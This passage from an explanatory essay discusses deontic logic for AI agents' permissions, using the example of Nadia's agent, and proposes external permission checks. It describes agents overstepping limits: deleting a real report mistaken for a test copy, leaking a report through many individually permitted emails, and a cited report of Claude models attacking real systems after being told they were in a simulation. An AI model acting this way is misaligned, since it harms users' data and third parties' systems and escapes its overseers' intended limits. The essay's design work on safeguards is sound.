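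The principle that permission to do A and then B implies permission to do A alone is not safe for every sequence. If a nurse may give medicine A and then medicine B, she should not necessarily be free to give A and stop. Ju and Nygren leave such principles optional. They prove completeness for any combination of eight of the conditions they study, but their method does not directly cover the condition behind this principle.

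They also consider a principle for prohibitions, which they call excluded Robin Hood. If it is forbidden to take money from the rich, it is also forbidden to take it and then give it to the poor. For Nadia's agent, this would mean that deleting a report without permission is a violation even if the agent restores it afterwards.

A logic of sequences can express the right restriction, but someone has to notice that the restriction is needed. Suppose the agent is permitted to email a summary of any one page of a 100-page report. After 100 emails, the team could know almost everything in the report, even though every email was permitted and no rule covered the total.

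### Mistakes about what an act is

An agent can also reason correctly from its permissions and still do the wrong thing because it has misidentified its own act. Suppose Nadia permits an agent to delete test copies, and it mistakes the real report for one. "I may delete test copies" is true, and the proof that the agent may delete this file is valid, but the premise that the file is a test copy is false.

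The optimisation problem in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* assumes that the agent's beliefs about its own decisions are automatically correct. This is reasonable for a decision such as "move right" but less so for "delete a test copy", because whether the agent does that depends on both its decision and the file.

Such errors are not always innocent. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models told they were in a simulation had attacked real systems. It attributed the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness.

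A permission check should therefore not rely on the agent's description of what it is about to do. For deletion, a separate program could look up which file the function call would remove and whether Nadia had marked it as a test copy. The program could be wrong too, but the agent's reasons for wanting to delete the file would not affect the result.
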